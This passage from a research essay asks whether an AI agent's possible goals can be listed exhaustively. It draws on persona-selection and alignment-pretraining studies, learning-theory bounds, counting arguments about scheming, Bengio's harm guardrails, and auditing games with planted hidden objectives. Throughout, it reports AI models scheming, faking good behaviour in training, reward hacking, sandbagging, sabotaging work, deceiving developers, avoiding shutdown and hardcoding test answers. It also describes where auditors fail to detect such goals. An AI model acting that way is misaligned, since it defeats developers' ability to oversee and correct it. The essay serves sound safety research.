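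The list has five items apart from the catch-all. The figures are estimates by three members of the project, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, of the chance that each kind of goal features prominently in Agent-3's behaviour.

| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the written specification for the AI says | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended, even where the specification differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
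| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, or aims such as power and knowledge that help with most other goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |

The three were considering the same imaginary training process, yet their figures for reward run from 5% to 50%. Kokotajlo gives the main argument for reward, which is that an agent with any other goal will sometimes score lower than it could have, and training will correct it. He also lists objections. Another goal may conflict with reward so rarely that a finite amount of training never corrects it, some other aim may track reward perfectly in training, and most people don't seem to care much about their own brain's reward signals. Informed people can evidently agree on how a system was trained and still disagree about which goals the training excludes.

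Comparing this list with the behavioural selection model shows how much depends on the way the categories are drawn. Schemers are a whole family in the model. Their closest match on the AI Futures list is "simple goals", one possibility within the catch-all category. Under this possibility, almost any goal might make Agent-3 try to do well in training. The catch-all also includes moral reasoning, through which an AI might argue itself into a new ideology. The model leaves this out, so someone working only from its causal graph could easily overlook it. However, the graph comes with a stated general assumption that critics can challenge, which a collection of opinions lacks.

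A commenter on *What goals will AIs have?* objected that its list sorts goals mostly by where they come from, when it may matter more whether an AI pursues outcomes or follows principles. An AI that tried to maximise a slightly wrong idea of wellbeing could be catastrophic, while one with a slightly wrong idea of honesty might only work badly. A list could include every source of goals and still not show which kind of AI to expect.

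### Goals inherited from text

Selection can only act on patterns that a network already has or happens to produce. A language model acquires most of its patterns in *pretraining*, a long first phase in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Developers then turn it into an assistant or agent in *post-training*, which includes any reinforcement learning.

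Predicting a story or an argument takes some grasp of what the people in it want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a network learning to predict text learns to simulate many characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. On this account, investigators should look for candidate goals among those of the characters in the training text.

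One of their examples is a goal that post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded. They started a private line of reasoning for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding its secret goal, and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the standard example in stories of AI takeover. Completing a leading sentence doesn't mean the model pursues the goal it names, but the paperclips almost certainly came from its pretraining text.

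Studies of networks' internal activity support the same conclusion. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts directions in a network's activity that correspond to character traits, and finds that directions from early in pretraining still change the model's behaviour after post-training. It concludes that post-training mainly adjusts how strongly such traits show. This is good evidence that post-trained models reuse material from pretraining, but it doesn't show that everything in them comes from there, and a trait is much less specific than a goal.

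Marks and colleagues think that their model "constrains the hypothesis space", because dangerous behaviour should have familiar causes such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than drives that no human would recognise. For the company, the general premise would be that the agent's goal is one that a character in its pretraining text could have had. Every goal on the company's list fits this premise, but so does apparent success, since the text must include many employees who try to impress their managers.

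The training process rules out less than it first appears to. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a hypothesis that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas rather than taking it from any one speaker. The result might be a patchwork of existing behaviours that values things its developers never intended. Investigators who listed every character in the training text would then still have to consider combinations of those characters. The if-else mixtures that Kokotajlo describes are among the simplest.

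### Whether the Assistant is all there is

Marks and colleagues ask how exhaustive their model is, meaning whether the system's behaviour could still surprise us if we fully understood the Assistant's goals and beliefs. The views they describe range from the network as a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster with alien goals of its own that plays the Assistant only while that suits it, to the network as something like an operating system, which runs the Assistant and has no goals.

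Post-training might build a simple mechanism for switching between personas. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an expert who lies about them. It could also learn to simulate an honest expert most of the time and switch to an honest person whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then mislead its users even though no persona lies, and an investigator who searched the personas for a dishonest motive wouldn't find one. Similarly, a system trained to hold users' attention might switch personas until one held it, even if no persona had that goal.

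Other possibilities involve characters besides the Assistant. Another persona might be playing the Assistant for its own reasons, or the network might be following a story in which a helpful AI later becomes harmful.

The evidence from Marks and colleagues doesn't decide between these views. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. A pretrained network behaves the same way, so this counts somewhat against a hidden agent with steady goals. In another test, the model had to continue a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time, while its pretrained version typically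 gave the two about equal chances. Something in the finished model favoured the Assistant's preferences even where the Assistant wasn't speaking. It might be a hidden agent that shares those preferences, or the Assistant's traits might be affecting other text.

Marks and his colleagues have two reasons to expect personas to explain most of a system's goal-directed behaviour. Post-training may teach a network little that is new, and adapting a persona is an easier way to fit the training than building another source of goals from nothing. But networks have learned to play chess and Go better than any human through reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without personas. Marks and his colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as companies do more post-training, and they are unsure about the second. They also write that the range of views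 they describe is not exhaustive. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account of the work, expresses similar confidence that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, and less confidence about how much of their behaviour it leaves unexplained.

### Changing what the network reads

If goals come from text, changing the text should change the behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most documents about AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one set of invented documents and well in the other.

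The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a *misaligned* one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They had based the invented documents on 2,671 of the scenarios and kept the other 1,503 separate to check that the models hadn't just learned the answers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

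| What the model read | Scenarios with matching documents | Separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, which carried over to scenarios the documents didn't cover. Training on additional documents about badly behaved AIs had a small effect that didn't carry over. The model trained on very little text about AI still chose the misaligned action in 22% to 31% of cases, so such text can't be the only source of these choices.

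The difference lasted through post-training, which trained all four models in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 34% of the scenarios with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. An investigator who knew only what text that model was trained on before post-training would have guessed wrong about how it compared with the others.

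These results show that pretraining text influences which of two actions a model picks. They are weaker evidence about goals, because the models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools, and pretraining was too expensive to repeat the runs and measure how much the results vary by chance. The study also left out reinforcement learning that rewards a model for passing automatic checks, which the company used to train its coding agent. It therefore doesn't show how much of an inherited tendency would survive strong selection.

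To combine the two accounts, the company could list only the goals that would have scored well in training and that a character in the text might have had. This list is shorter, but it misses the true goal if either premise is false. The company could instead list every goal that meets at least one of the conditions, which is safer but leaves far more goals for the trials to exclude. Either way, many of the listed goals would fit the training record equally well, and which of them a network learns depends on its inductive bias.

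## What learning theory can rule out

When several goals fit the training record equally well, the way a network learns may favour one of them. *Learning theory* is the mathematics of what a learner can get right about cases it hasn't seen. One of its basic theorems is about a learner that, like the company's investigators, discards every hypothesis the evidence contradicts.

### How many examples elimination takes

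The learner starts with a finite class H of hypotheses, each of which gives an answer for every possible input. It then receives *m* examples, each an input drawn independently from one fixed source and paired with the right answer. The learner eliminates every hypothesis that gets any example wrong. A hypothesis's *error* is the chance that it gets the next input from the same source wrong.

Call a hypothesis bad if its error is more than ε. A bad hypothesis gets through one example with a probability below 1 − ε, and through all *m* with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). The class contains |H| hypotheses, so the chance that any bad one gets through is at most |H|e^(−ε*m*). To keep that chance to δ or less, the learner needs

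*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With a million hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives 1,843 examples. After that many, we can be 99% sure that every surviving hypothesis is right at least 99% of the time. A thousand times as many hypotheses would require only 691 more examples, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

The company's investigators could use this theorem if each of their four goal hypotheses predicts exactly what the agent will do on every job. If one hypothesis correctly predicts what the agent does on every one of 600 randomly chosen jobs, the investigators can be 99% sure that it is wrong about at most 1 in 100 jobs of that kind.

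The theorem is much less useful for training the agent's network. For a network with 2 to the power 16 billion possible settings, the formula gives a sample size of 1.1 trillion examples. Networks often generalise well from far fewer, so something other than the size of the class must explain their success.

### What realizability adds

Textbooks usually state the theorem assuming *realizability*, meaning that the true function belongs to the class the learner searches. This is the exhaustiveness premise in mathematical form. But the proof that bad hypotheses are eliminated doesn't use it, because a bad hypothesis makes mistakes whether or not the true one is on the list. Realizability only guarantees that at least one hypothesis survives.

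If the true goal is not guaranteed to be on the list, the evidence may rule out every hypothesis. The investigators would then know that their list was incomplete, provided their trials were sound. Or a false hypothesis may survive because its predictions are nearly always right.

If nothing survives, the learner can still keep the hypothesis that made the fewest mistakes. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of examples after which every hypothesis's observed error is probably within ε of its real error:

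*m* ≥ (1/2ε²) ln(2|H|/δ).

For a million hypotheses and the same ε and δ, the guarantee requires about 95,600 examples. The error rate of the learner's choice is then at most 0.02 higher than that of the best hypothesis in the class. If the best hypothesis is wrong on 30% of jobs, the learner's choice can be wrong on up to 32% under the guarantee.

Unlike their disjunctive syllogism, learning theory may give the investigators good reason to trust a surviving hypothesis's predictions even if the agent's true goal was never on the list. But this applies only to predictions about cases from the same source as those used to test the hypothesis.

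### Low error on which jobs?

Suppose all 600 jobs come with a test suite and the proxy hypothesis predicts every one correctly, but the agent's actual goal is to look successful. The theorem still holds, because the two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour on jobs with test suites. It gives no guarantee about a job with no tests and a busy manager, because that job comes from a different distribution.

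Even within one source, a hypothesis with a low error can be wrong about important cases. If one job in a thousand offers a chance to disable oversight, a random sample of 600 jobs has a 55% chance of including no such job. A hypothesis that is wrong only about those jobs has an error of 0.1%, well below the 1% that the investigators accepted.

Developers can sometimes deal with this by changing the source of training episodes. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which a system learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the system still went right. Placing the coin randomly in about 2% of training episodes fixed the problem. The bound suggests why such a small share can be enough. If "go right" fails in 2% of episodes, its chance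 of succeeding in 500 episodes in a row is about 1 in 24,000.

Elimination doesn't fully explain the result, though. As the commenter points out, a huge number of strange policies would also fit the randomised episodes, yet the system learned to seek the coin. The commenter's explanation is that the strange policies are more complicated.

The theorem has a version that allows for such preferences. Give each hypothesis *h* a weight *p*(*h*) before seeing any data, with the weights adding up to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every survivor has an error of at most

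(ln(1/*p*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

A hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ that fits all 10,000 examples has, with 99% confidence, an error below 0.75%. The theorem shows that a learner can generalise from few examples if it usually settles on hypotheses that we could have given a high weight beforehand. It doesn't show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, because the weights can be anything as long as we fix them in advance.

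### Which functions a network favours

Even a two-input threshold unit, which can compute 14 policies, has an inductive bias towards simple functions. If we draw its two weights and its threshold at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, "always yes" comes up 28% of the time, and so does "always no". "Yes only if both inputs are yes" comes up 1.5% of the time. Treating all 14 policies as equally likely would give each about 7%.

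Larger networks also have strong biases. Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 problems give wrong sums elsewhere, yet trained networks get new sums right. They also cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained image classifiers to do badly on new images. These "poisoned" networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training images and less than 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on the new images. The architecture therefore allowed the bad functions, and many of the poisoned networks had weights close to those that ordinary training found.

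It is harder to say what kind of simplicity training favours. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes several meanings of simplicity. One is the length of the program we would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in ordinary code, which depends on the programming language. Another is the number of weights the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that training favours algorithms that use few weights, because the remaining weights can then be used to earn reward in other ways. He also mentions evidence from 2020 and 2021 that randomly chosen weights tend to give simple functions, but he had not looked into it in depth.

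Neither measure has to match what sounds simple in English. "Get the cheese" is shorter than a description of the corner-first goal that the maze-running network learned, so an investigator who ranked goals by description length would have predicted the wrong one.

The same difficulty affects arguments about schemers. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training could give it a very simple one. Carlsmith doubts that this would make the system much simpler. Any capable system has to represent ideas such as honesty and reward in detail anyway, so a schemer can be simpler only in whatever connects one of those ideas to its motives. Belrose and Pope argue that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. But language models already respond to small differences in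 wording when these matter to a task, so this preference can't make such a change in behaviour impossible.

### Measuring simplicity by volume

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, measures simplicity more exactly, by how much of the space of possible weights gives nearly the same good result.

If a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1, and its loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) is *a*² + *b*², the loss is low only when both weights are close to zero. Only 0.008% of all settings give a loss below 0.0001. If the network's output instead depends only on the product of the weights, so that the loss is *a*²*b*², either weight can be large if the other is small enough. In that case, 5.6% of settings give a loss below 0.0001, about 700 times as many. For a loss below 0.000001, the ratio is about 10,000.

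In general, the share of settings with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. λ is 1 in the first of these networks and ½ in the second. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many settings come very close to it.

Watanabe's theory applies this to a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates all of them on the data. After *n* examples, such a learner favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly

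*nL* + λ ln *n*,

where *L* is the solution's average loss per example. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 lower than another but a λ that is 50 higher. The learner prefers the simpler solution until it has seen about 670,000 examples, and after that it prefers the more accurate one. A learner of this kind might therefore follow a rough proxy for a long time and then switch to something closer to what its trainers rewarded, although the kind of data never changed.

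Goals that earn the same reward in training can have the same *L*, in which case their relative probability depends on λ. If their values of λ differ by 1, a million examples make the simpler goal, which has the lower λ, roughly a million times more probable. This would be nearly as good as elimination if investigators knew λ for every candidate. But measuring λ for a goal requires a network that has that goal, so they can't measure it for a goal they haven't thought of. An unlisted goal with a lower λ could be more probable than every goal on the list.

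The formula also describes a Bayesian learner with a great deal of data. Developers instead train networks by *gradient descent*, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. Because it follows one path from one starting point, it may never reach the solution that a Bayesian learner would prefer. Carlsmith mentions evidence from researchers who regard gradient descent as an approximation to Bayesian sampling. Even if that approximation predicts average accuracy well, it may be poor at predicting which of two equally accurate goals a network ends up with.

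### Counting the goals that would lead to scheming

Without a measured bias, some writers have tried to judge which kinds of goals are likely by counting the goals of each kind. Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a system that earns reward for collecting gold coins during each training episode. An agent that does well without scheming has to want something specific, such as gold coins, something that closely accompanies them, or the reward. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so other things being equal we should expect a schemer.

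Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it. He compares it to guessing where Bob ate dinner by counting restaurants. Bob's area may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide. Similarly, training might favor one class of models over another, however many goals each class contains.

Carlsmith also points out that selection can quickly overcome a large number of schemer-like goals. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ of them for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps would offset that ratio, and training a large model may take more than a million. But reward can separate two goals only if they lead to different scores, and a successful schemer scores well by definition. Carlsmith therefore puts more weight on the disadvantages of scheming,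 such as the extra reasoning a schemer needs to decide when to behave well. He thinks these disadvantages may be enough for training to favor other models.

The argument that persuades him is what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves real weight unless we have good reason to think that training avoids it. He admits that this argument is informal. Taking other considerations into account as well, he estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed system that understands its own situation and was developed with the standard methods of 2023.

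Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They parody the argument about scheming with one of the same form about memorisation. In their parody, networks that generalise must compute quite specific functions, while networks that only memorise their training data can do almost anything on other inputs. There are therefore more memorisers, so we should expect training to produce one. The addition network shows that this conclusion is false.

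They blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. The company's list has four entries, one of which is a long-term goal, so the principle gives that entry 25%. If the investigators replaced it with 97 separate long-term goals, the principle would give long-term goals a total of 97%, although nobody had learned anything about the agent.

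The parody shows that we can't treat all functions that fit the data as equally likely. The parody is weaker evidence against scheming, because a competent schemer also generalises well, giving correct sums on new addition problems for the same reason it gave them in training. Belrose and Pope note that training performance predicts test performance well even when the test data look fairly different from the training data, but such tests don't usually include a believable chance to escape human control.

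### What to count instead

In the comments on their essay, several people defend a corrected counting argument. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights than complicated ones do, so someone who counts settings should expect networks to generalise. This is true of the threshold unit, where far more settings compute "always no" than "yes only if both inputs are yes".

One commenter argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. "The goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness" because it leaves the goal open, so it covers every way of completing the sentence, and most of those are not helpfulness. Another commenter asks what the counting adds once we weight the options by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, we can still be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6, even though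 almost every guess about its bias is wrong.

The disagreement is partly about whether a network has a goal that is separate from its other machinery. Trying to complete the sentence "The goal is..." makes sense if a network stores a goal in one place and has general-purpose machinery for achieving whatever goal is stored there. Belrose and Pope think this is unlikely, because a network does better at a task when training shapes all of it for that task. In their view, talk of goals is a way of classifying behaviour, so we should ask which behaviour training produces. Answering that doesn't settle what the agent will do outside training, and they consider it an open question which learned patterns will determine its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

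| Argument | What it divides up | How it weights the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict counting argument | Individual goals, or the models that have them | Equally |
| Hazy counting argument | Classes of model, such as schemers | Partly by how many goals each class contains |
| Belrose and Pope's reply | Patterns of behaviour | By what trained networks have been observed to do |
| Corrected counting argument | Settings of the weights, or specifications of a network | By volume, or by length |

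*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the same dispute, compares it to a puzzle of Joseph Bertrand's. In the puzzle, we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random. Just as this chance depends on how we draw the line, the share of goals that are friendly has no definite value until we know how training selects them.

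A commenter objects that training does have some definite sample space, and that friendly goals would be rare in almost any sample space we could pick without building in very specific information. The post's author answers that, of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet natural selection has reliably produced legs. We don't know how hard it is to build a training process that is as reliable at producing AI that doesn't kill people. The author accepts that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train these systems.

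All of these counts have the same limitation for line 1 of the company's argument. At best, they assign probabilities to goals or classes of goals. A low probability is a reason to worry less about a goal, but it doesn't remove the goal from the list. Informed people can also disagree about how low the probability is, by a factor of 250 in the dispute over scheming.

### Acting on the worst credible theory

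A safety system could keep every hypothesis that is still credible and act on the most alarming one, so it might not need to identify which is true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove that this gives an upper limit on the risk of harm, provided the true theory started with a nonzero probability.

The system updates the probability of each theory on a list of theories about the world as observations come in. Let *W* be 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory. If the observations come from the world the true theory describes, *W* doesn't rise on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting value.

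The system then ranks the theories by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, the true theory stays in the set at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case,

actual probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives.

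A *guardrail*, a program that blocks dangerous actions, can therefore compare the right-hand side with a limit without determining which theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simple game with ten levers, in which a machine explodes if a payout is too large. The payouts follow one of 1,024 rules, and the system starts by treating them all as equally likely, so the true rule is on the list. α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, for 95% confidence. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to zero. As α approached 1, it rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. Values in between did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the theories' predictions.

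If the true theory starts with a probability of zero, no positive α is small enough and the theorem guarantees nothing. In the simplest case, the probabilities then settle on whichever listed theories are closest to the truth, and all of those might fail to predict the danger. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that bounds based on partial explanations of the data might avoid the need for one complete and correct theory.

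The method can handle some hypotheses that the evidence can't separate. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when someone records it. The two agree as long as the recording works, so no amount of ordinary data favours either. A cautious system can keep both and avoid any action that counts as harmful under either, including the first attempt to tamper with the records. For the coding agent, this would mean keeping both the intended goal and apparent success in the set and preparing for the worse of the two, which is possible only if someone has already thought of apparent success.

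### From a bound on harm to an honest predictor

Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have since turned this idea into a larger programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a *Scientist AI*, a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give a more formal argument for the system's central part, a network that estimates the probability of a statement given the data. They want this predictor to assess the risks of an agent's actions, so it must not have aims of its own.

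The new argument still requires realizability. The system considers causal models written as computer programs of any length, and at least one of them has to be correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this by noting that every known scientific model can be written as a program. This is the kind of very weak premise Norton recommends, but it makes the 2024 bound almost useless. Shorter programs start with higher probabilities, so if the true program takes 1,000 bits to write, its starting probability might be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The guardrail would then have to keep theories with probabilities that low, and some of those would predict disaster from any action.

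The 2026 paper doesn't use that bound. It measures safety by the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from the same data, so if the data contain too little about some danger, a perfectly honest predictor can miss it. The paper's main theorem is about a different risk, which is that training produces a predictor that hides danger. It groups predictors into bands with about the same training loss and states that

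probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so the conclusion depends on whether *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and very few patterns of error are coordinated like that. This is in effect a counting argument for safety. It is better than the strict argument for scheming because it weights predictors by how likely they are at the start of training and includes a term for how training changes those odds.

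The case for *C* is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions, so it would produce a dangerous predictor only by accident. That is plausible, but Goldstein's poisoned classifiers are a reason for caution. They fitted the training images about as well as ordinary networks did, yet ordinary training very reliably avoided them. Training can evidently favour some networks strongly over others with similar losses. In this case it happened to favour networks that people wanted, though nobody had written that bias into the loss.

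The paper sets out requirements for such a predictor but doesn't report building one. Its argument also doesn't cover the company's coding agent, which earned its reward for the results of its actions. The company could at most use an honest predictor to check the agent's proposed actions. To recognise a goal that the investigators had left off their list, the predictor would need enough data about similar agents.

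## How often investigators' lists have contained the answer

A good track record might show that the company's list is complete, even if no theory does. If investigators had drawn up hundreds of lists for agents like this one, and nearly all of them had included the true goal, the company could put a good deal of trust in line 1, even without knowing why the lists had succeeded. Compiling such a record requires cases where somebody knows the true goal, and the simplest way to know it is to train a goal into a model deliberately.

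### Games with a planted answer

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a particular goal or habit, and a second group tries to discover it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model detected the objective. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model with one goal, and a team that has learned the answer can't be tested on that model again.

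In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent playing the same game found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so both figures may be too high.

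Researchers gave another of Anthropic's agents a description of a behaviour, and it built a test for that behaviour. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The two agents worked on different models, so 88% and 13% aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that testing a goal somebody has named is much easier than thinking of it.

AuditBench comes closer to measuring line 1 directly. It has 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some versions flatter the user, and others subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests. The versions most like the company's agent respond to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the program and presenting it as a complete solution. Sheshadri and colleagues taught half of the models their behaviour through example conversations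 and the other half through documents describing it. They then trained all of them not to confess.

An AI investigator, running on one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each version and finished with ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten matched the planted behaviour, so the failure rate is the share of runs in which the list did not include the planted behaviour.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Truth among the ten guesses | Truth missing |
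|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| A way to push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% | 77.7% |
| A helper that forces many different openings on the model's replies | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| A helper that gives the model many pieces of plain text to continue | 58.0% | 42.0% |

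Results also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to generate the right one from a large space of possibilities. For the models that cheat on impossible problems, one tool found internal features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for the cheating. In another case, the Petri summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

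A borrowed list can help investigators find some behaviours and miss others. Petri's standard scenarios mostly stage opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Investigators who read the Petri summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as those who didn't, and half of these investigators used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for investigators without the summaries, but found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. The company also borrowed its four goals, from the literature on AI risk, and its investigators may have looked less hard for anything that literature doesn't discuss.

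### How exact does a hit have to be?

Whether a list contained the answer depends on how close a guess must be to count. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers to a direct question and described the model's planted quirk exactly in 62% of cases, or 49% for models that had learned the quirk from another model's outputs. In a typical inexact description, the auditor recognised "advocacy for animal welfare" but missed that the model withheld information from users who might harm animals. An investigator with only the vaguer description couldn't predict how the model would respond to a farmer asking about slaughter. As with the broad and narrow readings of "proxies", accepting vague entries improves an investigator's record but makes it less informative.

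When a model without a quirk was instructed not to deny having goals, the same auditor rarely concluded that it had no quirk. The auditor usually said the model had a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model. A list that always contains a plausible goal can therefore look successful even when there is no quirk to find.

The behaviour planted in a model may not be quite the right answer either. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 smaller AuditBench models. Only seven showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. An investigator who leaves a planted behaviour off the list has not made much of a mistake if the model hardly shows it.

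### When the rules complete the list

In some games, investigators receive the complete list of possible answers. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a game with five versions of a Claude model, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign. An auditor had to say which were which. The auditor, a researcher who audits Anthropic's real releases, classified all five correctly within two hours, with the help of about 2,100 test conversations from an automated agent. The agent's report and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had noticed sabotage by the other two in individual conversations but left it out when summarising thousands of them.

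*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could identify models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do worse on a test than they could. One team trained five models, of which two sandbagged and three were benign but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team had 160 person-hours and classified one of the five correctly, calling all three benign models sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly.

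The true answer was on the list for every model in both games, because each model either had the planted fault or didn't. The games therefore test lines 2 to 4 of the company's argument, but not line 1. The sandbagging result still shows that investigators with a complete list can rule out the wrong item. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from ten models (including the practice round) and one investigating team.

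In every auditing game, people had to think of the goal before they could plant it. This favours the investigators, who share much of their vocabulary and many of their worries with the people who planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow, explicit training leaves traces that may be easier to detect than those of a behaviour that developed more diffusely. Other features of AuditBench made the investigator's task harder, since it was a small model and the models it examined were trained not to confess. But no auditing game can show how well people would do at finding a goal that nobody has thought of.

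### Misalignment from insecure code

Some of the best-known recent results began with models doing things the researchers weren't looking for. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to make a model write code with security flaws. They found that it also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and called this *emergent misalignment*.

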